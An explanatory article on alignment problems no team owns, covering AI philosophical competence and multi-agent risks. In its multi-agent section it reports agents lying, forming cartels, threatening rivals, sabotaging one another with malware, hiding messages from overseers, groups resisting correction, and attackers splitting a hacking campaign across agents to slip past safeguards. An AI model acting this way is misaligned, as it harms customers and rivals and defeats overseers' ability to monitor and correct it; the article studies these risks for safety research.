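# Cross-cutting alignment problems that no research team or funding category owns

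## What is a cross-cutting alignment problem?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. "Goals" can mean a user's literal instruction, the intention behind it, or something as broad as human values, and a system can satisfy one of these while failing another. The companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) align them largely through training. For example, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

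Most alignment research fits clearly within one subfield, but solving a cross-cutting problem takes work from several and is the main task of none. The relation between alignment and misuse is one example. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants to cause serious harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think some methods could in principle avoid this tradeoff. It isn't clear that finding those methods is the job of either the people who train models to follow instructions or the people who block dangerous requests.

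### How the field divides its work

The broadest split is between technical work, which changes or measures AI systems, and governance, which changes the rules and institutions around them. Technical work has several branches, and efforts against misuse and theft are usually counted separately.

| Part of the field | Question its researchers try to answer |
| --- | --- |
| Training methods | How can developers train a system to pursue the intended goal, even in situations that the training did not cover? |
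| Interpretability | What happens inside the system to produce its behaviour? |
| Evaluation | What can the system do, and what does it tend to do? |
| Oversight | How can people judge and correct a system whose abilities exceed their own? |
| Misuse safeguards | How can a developer stop people from using the system to do harm? |
| Security | How can a developer keep thieves away from the system, and keep the system away from things it should not touch? |
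| Governance | Which rules should bind those who build and use AI, and who should enforce them? |

These categories overlap. Monitoring a system in use, for instance, helps against both malicious users and a misaligned model. Still, something like this division shapes which problems developers take on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches very skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It lists four sources of risk: misuse, misalignment, honest mistakes by the system, and "structural risks". Structural risks are harms that arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls.

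The plan covers misuse and misalignment but leaves structural risks out of scope. Shah and colleagues sensibly argue that structural risks often need bespoke solutions, including new norms or institutions that one developer can't create. They add that their technical work should still help, since regulators can ask for more once developers know how to train a model towards an arbitrary target. But they don't say who should work on structural risks, beyond governance in general.

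Other reports divide the field differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include threats to human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) groups research into risk assessment, development, control after deployment and, as a new fourth category, the resilience of society when prevention fails. Both classifications can accommodate problems that Shah and colleagues set aside, but including a problem in a report doesn't make anyone responsible for working on it.

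### One human and one system, or many of each

The idea that something important lies outside ordinary alignment work can be traced fairly clearly to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). ARCHES describes the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to a system and need to be able to understand it, instruct it, and take back control if understanding and instruction fail. It sorts cases by the number of parties. In "single/single" delegation, one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system. The stakeholder can be an institution if it is united enough to behave like one person. In "multi/multi" delegation, many stakeholders delegate to many systems, and there are two mixed cases in between. ARCHES observed that most technical research on catastrophic AI risk in 2020 was about one human and one system.

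They argue that solving alignment for one human and one system isn't enough. Suppose researchers succeed, and one institution can safely delegate to one powerful system. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it because so much depends on what it does. Its creators may disagree about how to use it. They will also have a financial motive to copy and sell it, and rival groups will have strong reasons to build their own. Success therefore tends to produce, fairly soon, a world of many humans and many systems, which the original solution was not designed for.

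The sheer number of AI operations makes the task harder. In a follow-up post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch considers an operation involving AI that happens a million times, where a single failure would be a disaster. Being just 55% sure that all million go well requires being about 99.99994% sure of each (0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55). No ordinary test of a single system can provide close to that much confidence. The calculation also leaves out interactions between the systems.

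Critch and Krueger give reasons to think people would cope with a many-to-many world. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and a loose community of engineers with no formal hierarchy agreed on the protocols that run the internet. As a counterexample, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms belonging to competing parties drove the stock market into a sudden collapse. These few cases can't settle the question, and Critch and Krueger don't claim that they do. They conclude that it would be wise to work out the technical problems of many-to-many delegation before society urgently needs the answers, a value judgement that is weaker than a prediction of disaster and easier to defend.

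Critch thinks that starting with one human and one system is a good first step for researchers. But he worries because researchers building more capable AI also saw their work as a step towards safe applications, and gave too little thought to the later steps.

Multi-agent problems have received more attention since 2020. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) gives multi-agent alignment its own entry, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for adversarial testing of groups of agents. Yet Shah and colleagues mention Critch and Krueger's many-to-many failures in a footnote, where they class most of the resulting harms as structural risks, which their plan does not cover.

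### Four examples

One of the four problems that best illustrate the pattern concerns philosophy. People may come to rely on AI systems for questions that no experiment can settle, such as what would count as a good future, and it is unclear how to train or grade that kind of reasoning. Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, describes AI philosophical competence in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* as "largely still illegible and hence neglected". An illegible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can't readily see.

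Großmann argues that alignment does not generally compose, so AI systems that are each aligned on their own can form a harmful collective when they interact. Testing one system at a time may miss this.

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human work these depend on, without any sudden takeover. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. The disaster they described most often was takeover by a misaligned system, and only some stressed slower threats like gradual disempowerment.

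The last example is the joint failure of safety methods. Developers use several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, an approach called defence in depth. This gives much less protection if one cause can defeat several safeguards at once, for example if the AI systems that monitor a misaligned model are also misaligned.

### Owners, and three ways of lacking one

A problem has an owner if some person or body has a mandate for it, staff to work on it, money to pay them, and someone to answer to if the work doesn't get done. All four matter. A university group that publishes a paper on interacting agents has staff and money, but nobody will complain if it moves on to another topic next year. A government committee may have a mandate and no researchers. An unowned problem is one that people widely call important and that has no owner in this sense. (Most topics in the world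 have no owner, and for most of them that is fine.)

Three situations are easy to confuse here, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes hardly anyone works on a cross-cutting problem. When Critch looked for research on making AI robust at the level of whole institutions or societies, he found one relevant paper, with eight citations, and little else.

In other cases, many people work on a problem but nobody is responsible for all of it. One example is the risks of AI agents, which are systems that take actions rather than only producing text. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, responsibility for these risks is spread across developers, the firms that deploy agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and no single actor can make agents safe. There are many papers on the subject, but nobody has the job of checking that the separate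 efforts fit together.

A problem can also have an owner that is much too small for it. Critch's example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and decisions are. He guessed that about half of the world's progress on it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with a small research staff. Such a problem might need only more money and more hires, not a new institution.

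The terms "neglectedness" and "tractability" help describe these situations, though neither measures ownership. Neglectedness is how few people already work on a problem and how little money it receives. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Funders often weigh both alongside the size of the problem.

Some research areas become less neglected faster than others. Critch gave areas neglect scores out of ten, which he called entirely subjective. The score for robustness to unfamiliar inputs fell from 5 in 2015 to 3 in 2020, with a forecast of 1 for 2030, because companies can't sell products that break when conditions change. Agent foundations went from 9 to 8, with a forecast of 7. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of full-time technical staff across the field has risen by 21% a year. The largest categories are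 miscellaneous technical research, the safety of language models, and interpretability. Some cross-cutting work may well fall under "miscellaneous", but a headcount can't show whether anyone there is responsible for it.

### The dispute over what "AI safety" covers

How central these problems look depends partly on how people define AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that a discipline's borders affect who works with whom, which research gets priority and which experts policymakers listen to. They compare three accounts of AI safety. The widest, which they defend, includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The second limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that finds hazards in engineered systems, estimates how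 likely they are and reduces them.

They prefer the wide account for two reasons. It explains why such different projects belong together, from philosophical arguments about power-seeking to software that detects anomalous inputs. It should also reduce harm in practice, since nobody could dismiss a useful project merely because it fell outside a narrower definition.

The four examples all fit the wide account. They mostly fit the account restricted to catastrophes too, since some researchers who define the field that way list the permanent disempowerment of humanity among the outcomes they fear. The engineering account, however, leaves cross-cutting problems out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that it would exclude conceptual work on alignment and many governance proposals, and it is hard to see what an engineer would test to find out whether an AI system reasons well about ethics.

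Definitions that refer to one system at a time cause similar trouble. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as an AI system's property of avoiding unintended harm, and assigns deliberate attacks to security. Harm that arises between two systems, each of which behaves properly alone, does not fit neatly into either category.

Others object to equating alignment with safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which the security firm Trail of Bits first published in 2023, argues that a system can meet its designers' intent and still be unsafe, so its risks must be assessed however good that intent is. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on AI openness and safety, likewise prefers to define safety broadly, as the absence of harm to people or the environment from what a system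 does.

A wide definition of AI safety is probably better for cross-cutting problems, but it only determines which projects belong to the field. Counting every project that reduces harm as AI safety would make the field responsible for many problems without making any particular team responsible for any of them.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who wrote with whom across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, the community that works on fairness, accountability and present-day harms. The papers came from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one community, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. Gradual disempowerment seems to need both communities, because it involves jobs and political power as well as the control of AI.

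Those figures overstate how separate the two communities are. About half of authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both. The sample also leaves out preprints, where much safety research first appears, and co-authorship doesn't measure who reads whose work.

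## Can AI systems be trusted to do philosophy, and whose problem is it?

Many decisions about AI depend on unsettled philosophical questions. A government deciding whether AI systems deserve legal protection needs some view of which things can be conscious. An AI system that bargains with rivals able to predict its behaviour needs a rule for choosing, and decision theory (the study of what makes a choice rational) offers several conflicting rules. Anyone planning for the far future needs a view about how much possible future people matter.

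Wei Dai thinks AI systems may handle philosophical questions badly because people know so little about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is. A person or AI system has metaphilosophical competence if they understand what this reasoning is and what makes it good, well enough to do it reliably or judge it.

### Dai's argument

Dai starts from the claim that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he lists five ways this could still go well:

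- People solve the important problems in advance and build the answers into AI.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that into AI.
- AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulated humans.
- The world stops technological progress for a long period of reflection, perhaps thousands or millions of years.
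- AI systems stay under their users' correction, and enough users care about getting philosophy right.

He thinks something is likely to go wrong on each route because of competition, poor coordination and people's own unreliability.

The third route is closest to how companies build AI now, and Dai explains his doubts about it in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. It is slow, and nobody can tell when it has finished. He compares it to a hypothetical computer, proposed by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can keep revising its output. The computer has solved a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but someone looking at its current output can't tell whether it will change.

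Dai then divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and changing in some hidden way as a result, which affects later proposals and evaluations. A developer could train a model to imitate the evaluations and then search for the arguments that score best. Dai concedes that this might work, but it leaves out the proposing, for which he thinks there are too few examples to learn from, and the hidden change, which nobody can observe. He sees no way to be confident that leaving these out is safe until we understand philosophy better.

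The point about proposing ideas looks weaker now than it did in 2019, because language models learn from a huge amount of written argument and produce new arguments on request. Someone still has to judge which of those arguments are good, and Dai's case is strongest there.

Dai illustrates this in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators at the time often drew hands with four or six fingers. Hands took up a small part of the training data, and most pictures of them were poor. But anyone can spot a badly drawn hand, human anatomy is well understood, and developers can take more photographs. Philosophy has the same shortage of good data but none of these advantages. Dai later added that AI-drawn hands had improved a lot, which fits his argument because people could see the errors in them.

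If Dai is right, AI will improve unevenly. In a 2016 forum discussion he predicted that AI would help first with activities that people understand mathematically, such as chess and finding proofs, and that moral philosophy would be among the last to benefit. Companies may widen the gap by spending more on technical ability, which customers pay for. New technology would then create new philosophical choices faster than people could work out good answers. Dai worries in particular about AI systems that become very good at persuasion, because people may have no defence against bad but convincing arguments. He also worries that people will use AI to make their present values permanent, perhaps to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology.

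He doesn't claim to have proved any of this. When asked about the details, he said he was "pretty uncertain" and that this uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. He also sees a significant chance that it won't be hard to get philosophy right enough for a pretty good future.

### A proof and a population

Two questions show what training can and can't reward.

Suppose a developer asks a model to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². (For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 = 3².) The model can show that the claim holds for *n* = 1, and that if it holds for *n* it also holds for *n* + 1, because *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². A proof-checking program can test every step and return a 1 or a 0. The developer can repeat this millions of times without a human judge, and eloquent writing doesn't improve the model's score. The program can't check that the formal statement matches what the developer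 meant, but a person can do that quickly for a question like this one.

Now suppose the developer asks which of two futures is better. Future A has 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 100. Future B has 1 trillion people, each with a welfare of 2. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Theory | Value of A | Value of B | Better future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
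| Total welfare | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | B |
| Average welfare | 100 | 2 | A |

Both theories have consequences that many people find hard to accept. If total welfare is what matters, for any happy population, a vast enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. If the average is what matters, creating people who suffer would improve a world whose existing inhabitants suffer even more.

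A training signal can reward correct arithmetic here and a fair statement of each theory, and it can penalise a model that misses the awkward consequences. But it can't reward choosing the right theory, because there's no answer key. If the developer asks people to rate the answers, the model learns what those people already believe or find persuasive. Raters who favour total welfare would produce a different model from raters who favour average welfare, and both models would score steadily better with their own raters.

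The choice matters a great deal if anyone acts on it. One commenter on *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* argues that on all the popular theories of how to value populations, it would be a coincidence if the best use of resources involved minds of human size. The commenter expects the theories to favour either a small number of far larger minds or a huge number of far smaller ones. So a system that applied one of these theories confidently might choose a future with no humans in it. (The commenter also thinks that things other than welfare matter, which a theory of this kind leaves out.)

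The contrast between the two questions isn't absolute. A lot of philosophy consists of valid reasoning, which training on proofs may well improve. Another commenter on the same post observes that philosophy needs abilities close to the core of general intelligence, such as reasoning precisely, noticing confusion and turning it into useful questions. This suggests that AI will get better at philosophy as it gets better at everything else. It also suggests that it would be difficult to make philosophy improve faster than the rest, and Dai is worried about the gap between them.

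### Is it a separate problem from control?

Some of the best objections to Dai come from people who agree that the philosophical problems are real. Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that an AI system that learns what people want from how they behave would have to do moral philosophy as a human would, and do it well. In the comments, Dai complained that few people outside a small circle acknowledged this part of the problem. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that metaphilosophy and controlling AI are separate problems, and that worries about metaphilosophy shouldn't much reduce his enthusiasm for his work on control.

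Christiano was answering an older view that people must settle a wide range of philosophical questions before they build advanced AI, because the answers will then be locked in. He argued that if people can keep control of their AI systems, they don't have to lock anything in. He granted that ignorance would do some harm in the meantime. People might, for example, misjudge how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of speed, or bargain badly. But he tentatively thought the total harm from philosophical error would be modest "over the next subjective century". He also thought, though not firmly, that Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would speed up different kinds of work. He was much more confident that the problems are separate.

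Dai didn't really contest the division of labour. He said he didn't want to discourage Christiano and knew of no better way for Christiano to spend his time. He objected to researchers who wrote as if people had well-defined values and merely made predictable mistakes in pursuing them. Their silence about the further difficulties could mislead policymakers.

Christiano seems right that someone can work on keeping AI under control without first solving population ethics. His estimate that little would be lost is less secure. A subjective century presumably means a century's worth of experience and thought, which could pass in far fewer calendar years if AI speeds up thinking. Two of his exceptions, haste and bargaining, also involve choices that could come early in the development of advanced AI. And if control researchers leave metaphilosophy to others, there may be nobody to work on it.

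### Can it wait?

A related reply is that people can postpone these questions if AI systems are correctable, meaning that people can change their instructions, retrain them or switch them off. People wouldn't need a theory of population ethics by the time advanced AI arrives, as long as the AI system left the decision to them, and it could later help them think. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Vladimir Nesov agreed that the philosophical problems would probably take far too long to formulate beforehand. He concluded that researchers should work out how an AI system's values could incorporate the results of future philosophy, whatever they turn out to be.

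Dai and a commenter who was drafting an opinion for a newsletter had the fullest exchange on this in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. The commenter was most optimistic about the route that relies on correctable AI, and expected enough of its overseers to care about getting philosophy right.

Dai answered that those people's values might be distorted in the meantime. Someone could use AI to manipulate them deliberately. A well-meaning system could also do it by accident, since it would have to ask its overseers about many unfamiliar things, and the questions could skew their judgement. He also saw risks in letting either users or companies control AI systems. If users had control, competing companies would give them what they asked for, including risky things, while company control would give a few people enormous power, which tends to corrupt.

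The commenter had a good response to the worry about questions. Overseers could ask the AI to help develop a theory of how values get corrupted, and have it hold back the dangerous questions until the theory was ready. More generally, if people could make progress on metaphilosophy now, they should find it easier with a correctable AI's help. Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is poor at philosophy won't help much with it, at least compared with how much it speeds up technology.

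They disagree mainly about whether AI will widen the gap between technical and philosophical progress, and neither had data. The commenter thought the gap might even shrink, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so leave a lot of room for improvement, but called this intuition "extremely fragile". Dai pointed out that nobody had proposed a safe way to speed up philosophy with machine learning.

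The commenter conceded that Dai's points counted against the claim that correctable AI would "just work". This matters for ownership because postponing philosophy is only safe if someone protects the people who will do it later from manipulation, by AI or through AI. The commenter thought deliberate manipulation was more a matter for strategy and policy than for technical research, and wanted more work on it.

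### Would people trust a system that is bad at philosophy?

A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* argued that the problem should largely correct itself, because people won't hand over power to a system they know is bad at philosophy, just as they wouldn't employ an AI as a mathematician if they thought it was bad at mathematics. The commenter also thought that it seems easy to notice when a system is bad at philosophy.

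The same commenter anticipated the reply that people may not be able to tell good philosophy from bad. But this is also true of other things. For example, an AI might design an economic policy that looks good but does harm. Researchers already study how to train systems to give good answers when people can only reward answers that look good. The commenter thought it more productive to solve that general problem than to single out philosophy.

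Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but a philosophical mistake might be permanent if it leads them to lock in the wrong values. This explains why philosophy deserves special concern, but it doesn't show that philosophy needs special methods, so it doesn't refute the commenter's suggestion. Leaving philosophy to general research on oversight has a practical problem, because the natural way to check a method for judging AI answers is to test it on questions researchers can already answer, and success there may not carry over to population ethics.

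The claim that incompetence is easy to notice looks weaker. In the population example, a model could do the arithmetic perfectly, explain both theories better than most textbooks and still be wrong about which future to choose. Readers who checked the arithmetic and explanations would be encouraged to trust the choice, which nobody can check. Some experts already seem fairly comfortable relying on AI. Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, writes that philosophers on social media have spent the past year discussing colleagues who actively embrace AI in their research, and that many others sympathise. Those colleagues may be using it sensibly, and using AI for research is very different from giving it power, but doubts about its philosophical ability have not kept it out of philosophy.

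### How could anyone test for it?

A test has to separate skill with philosophical theories from good philosophical judgement. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows how. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both boxes. An open box beside it holds $1,000. Evidential decision theory treats the player's choice as evidence about what the predictor did:

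- Taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

So evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause. Since the choice can't change what is already in the closed box, the theory recommends taking both boxes, which always yields $1,000 more. An examiner can mark a model right or wrong on what each theory recommends. But decision theorists disagree about what the player should actually do, so a model's answer to that question shows only the model's attitude. A benchmark that combined both kinds of question in one score would be hard to interpret.

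One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed using agreement between models to test their philosophical judgement. Researchers would build a series of improving models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with each other and with human reasoning that the models had not seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could take actions that most of the models judged acceptable. Dai objected that all the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought of and therefore nobody had tested. The models may also agree because they learned from the same books. That objection applies to human philosophers as well, but they can't be copied in large numbers as models can.

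Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, discussed similar ideas in a podcast with Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar there. Adelstein thinks that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future, so his view depends on people being able to trust AI with moral philosophy. They discussed two schemes. One was to have AI systems design the tests, and the other was to train systems on different principles of reasoning and see whether they converge. The host, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

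Agreement may be the wrong thing to look for. A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* points out that philosophical traditions often ignore one another instead of settling their disputes. The commenter found ChatGPT rather "analytic", close to the style dominant in English-speaking departments, and said friends from the continental European tradition disliked it for that. A panel of philosophers can't provide a standard for judging AI's philosophy if philosophers don't share one for judging each other's work.

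### Who works on it

In 2024 Dai joked that more people were visibly working on how AI draws hands than on its philosophical reasoning. He described the work on philosophy as one self-taught person writing about a crude analogy. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety priorities, has since claimed that nobody works on the problem full-time.

The research group AI Impacts has published essays that take quite different approaches to automating philosophy. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* treats philosophical reasoning as the ability to divide a subject into the right concepts, as early philosophers did for physics, and proposes to formalise the mental procedures behind it. *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* starts from existing language models' ability to reliably perform language tasks of medium complexity many thousands of times. In a 2026 Forethought interview,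 Moorhouse and Dai discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether well-designed institutions could be enough even if philosophers never agree.

This evidence neither refutes nor confirms Dickens's claim. An essay or an interview doesn't show that anyone works on the problem full-time, and a researcher inside an AI company could spend all year on it and publish nothing. Even with a full-time researcher, the problem would have no owner unless somebody was accountable for the work.

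It's also hard to say which existing group should take the problem on. Philosophers know the arguments but don't train the models, and the people who train and evaluate models have no answer key to check against. The subject is also too vague to assign easily. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) calls the concept of metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", because thinking hard enough about any problem leads there. Narrower tasks look easier to assign, such as testing whether a model can tell a valid argument from one that is merely persuasive.

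Dai thinks that in a saner civilisation, many philosophy professors would work with AI researchers, and there would be large prizes with enough staff to filter out bad entries. There might also be serious debate about slowing AI until metaphilosophy catches up. According to a correspondent of his on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai's first choice is to pause AI development and enhance human intelligence, which would leave much of the work to governments and biologists.

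## What does testing one model at a time miss?

Developers usually test one model at a time, checking, for example, whether its code runs or whether it refuses a dangerous request. Testing each system alone can miss multi-agent risk, which is the risk of harm from interactions between AI systems.

In training, a person or program usually scores a model on its own attempts. Many models now work as agents. An agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government). To evaluate an agent, a developer puts it in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), sets it a task and records what it does. The developer may run thousands of copies at once, but usually treats each run as a separate trial.

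Developers publish many of their results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found very little in these cards about groups of agents. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has some basic tests of what several agents can do together. The only other multi-agent test is Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing simulated businesses.

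A test of one agent mostly holds its surroundings fixed. In a group, the surroundings include other agents, which respond to what the first one does. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten different agents need ten solo tests, but they form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, before anyone varies the number of copies of each agent or who can talk to whom.

### Two faithful agents on one lake

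Suppose two companies fish the same lake, and each uses an AI agent to decide how much to catch. Each company is its agent's principal, meaning the party the agent acts for. The agents can hold back or overfish, and the companies earn these profits (company A's first):

| | B's agent holds back | B's agent overfishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A's agent holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A's agent overfishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

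Company A tests its agent by telling it what Company B's agent will do and checking whether it earns as much as it can. Overfishing earns 5 instead of 3 if B's agent holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B's agent overfishes, so an agent that always overfishes gets a perfect score. Company B runs the same test and gets the same result. When both agents fish the lake, each company earns 1, though each would have earned 3 if both agents had held back.

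Both agents are aligned in the sense used here, since each pursues its principal's goal. If company A alone retrained its agent to hold back, its profit would fall from 1 to 0. A fine of 2.5 for overfishing would solve the problem, because holding back would then earn 3 instead of 2.5 if the other agent held back, and 0 instead of −1.5 if the other agent overfished. But someone would need authority over both companies to collect the fine.

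The companies might avoid overfishing without a regulator if their agents meet repeatedly. Let *q* be the chance that each season is followed by another, and suppose each agent will overfish forever once the other has done so. If both agents hold back, each earns 3 a season, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *q*). An agent that overfishes first earns 5 that season and 1 in each later season, for an expected total of 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Holding back is at least as good when *q* is 0.5 or more.

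They might also escape if the agents are very similar. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI agents may often deal with near-copies of themselves. An agent that follows evidential decision theory, which recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem, would treat its choice as evidence about the other's. If the two choices match with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from holding back and 5 − 4*p* from overfishing, so it holds back when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that follows causal decision theory overfishes regardless of *p*. Both kinds of agent overfish when they already know the other player's choice, so Company A's test can't distinguish them.

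### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. The lake is a conflict in this sense, even though the agents don't fight. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

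To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving conventions. One learned the American rule of moving right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned from Indian training data to move left. A separate model described each traffic scene to both drivers. The pair failed in 2 of 40 simulations before the special training, but after it they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40.

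Either driver could have done well on a road where all the other drivers followed the same rule it did. The gap is much too large to be chance, but the researchers chose conventions that clash, so the experiment can't show how often such failures would happen in practice. They expect better communication between models to solve many of these problems, except where agents have to decide in a split second or can't spare the resources to communicate.

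Conflict is less likely to disappear as models improve, since a more capable agent may just be better at pursuing its own side's interests. Hammond and colleagues cite the GovSim benchmark, in which Piatti and others tested 15 language models in 2024 on sharing a fishing lake, grazing a common pasture and limiting industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

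Anderson describes a more recent experiment by Anthropic, which put several Claude agents in a shared codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some used malware to sabotage others. Anthropic had set them incompatible goals, so some conflict was inevitable, but nothing in the task required them to go that far.

The clearest example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across markets with any competition. This software was far simpler than a modern language model, and the researchers inferred collusion from the margins because there was no agreement to observe. Still, the study is better evidence about the world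 than a simulation, and it suggests that sellers' programs can learn to keep prices high without anyone instructing them to.

Language models may also be able to collude in secret. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer wouldn't notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. The researchers asked for the hidden messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would send them unprompted.

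Training agents to cooperate more is not a sufficient fix, because cooperation between agents can harm other people. The payoffs from the lake could equally describe two petrol stations. If both "hold back" by keeping their prices high, each earns 3 at its customers' expense. A disposition that saves the fish would also raise the price of petrol, and a developer can't tell which effect it will have by looking at the agent alone.

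### How a group comes to differ from its members

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Network effects, selection pressures and emergent agency matter most for testing, because they explain how a group can acquire properties that its members lack.

Because of network effects, a small change in one agent, or in who communicates with whom, can greatly change what the whole group does. For example, if each agent in a chain of eight passes on a report correctly 95% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, the report arrives intact only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), even though 95% might be good enough for one agent. Bad ideas can spread too, but the evidence on this is mixed. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of misaligned behaviour between agents is easy to limit for now. He suspects this result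 may partly be because it's hard to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real group.

Selection pressures come from what developers reward and which agents people choose to use. In Vending Bench Arena, for example, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8. This side effect is more worrying because making an agent harder to exploit is a sensible aim. Anthropic found the side effect in one of the few tests that involve other agents.

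Emergent agency means that new abilities or goals appear when people combine parts that seem harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for cyber espionage by dividing the campaign among several agents so that each agent's part looked harmless. Anderson also cites two more general results. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showed that a group can resist correction even if every agent in it would accept correction individually. The second result is a particular problem for developers, who rely on being able to correct a system when other safety measures fail.

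*Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and other Google DeepMind researchers, applies this reasoning to AGI. It argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents, rather than as the single system that most safety research assumes. One agent might be good at research, for instance, while others write code or manage money, and together they could do things that none of them can do alone. No single agent would then count as AGI, and safeguards that depend on one model's test scores might never come into force.

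They propose that agents deal with one another inside controlled virtual economies. Market rules would shape the agents' incentives, agents would build reputations, and people could audit transactions and intervene. This fits the lake example well, since such an economy could include something like the fine. It also has the same gap, because somebody has to run the economy and make rival companies use it.

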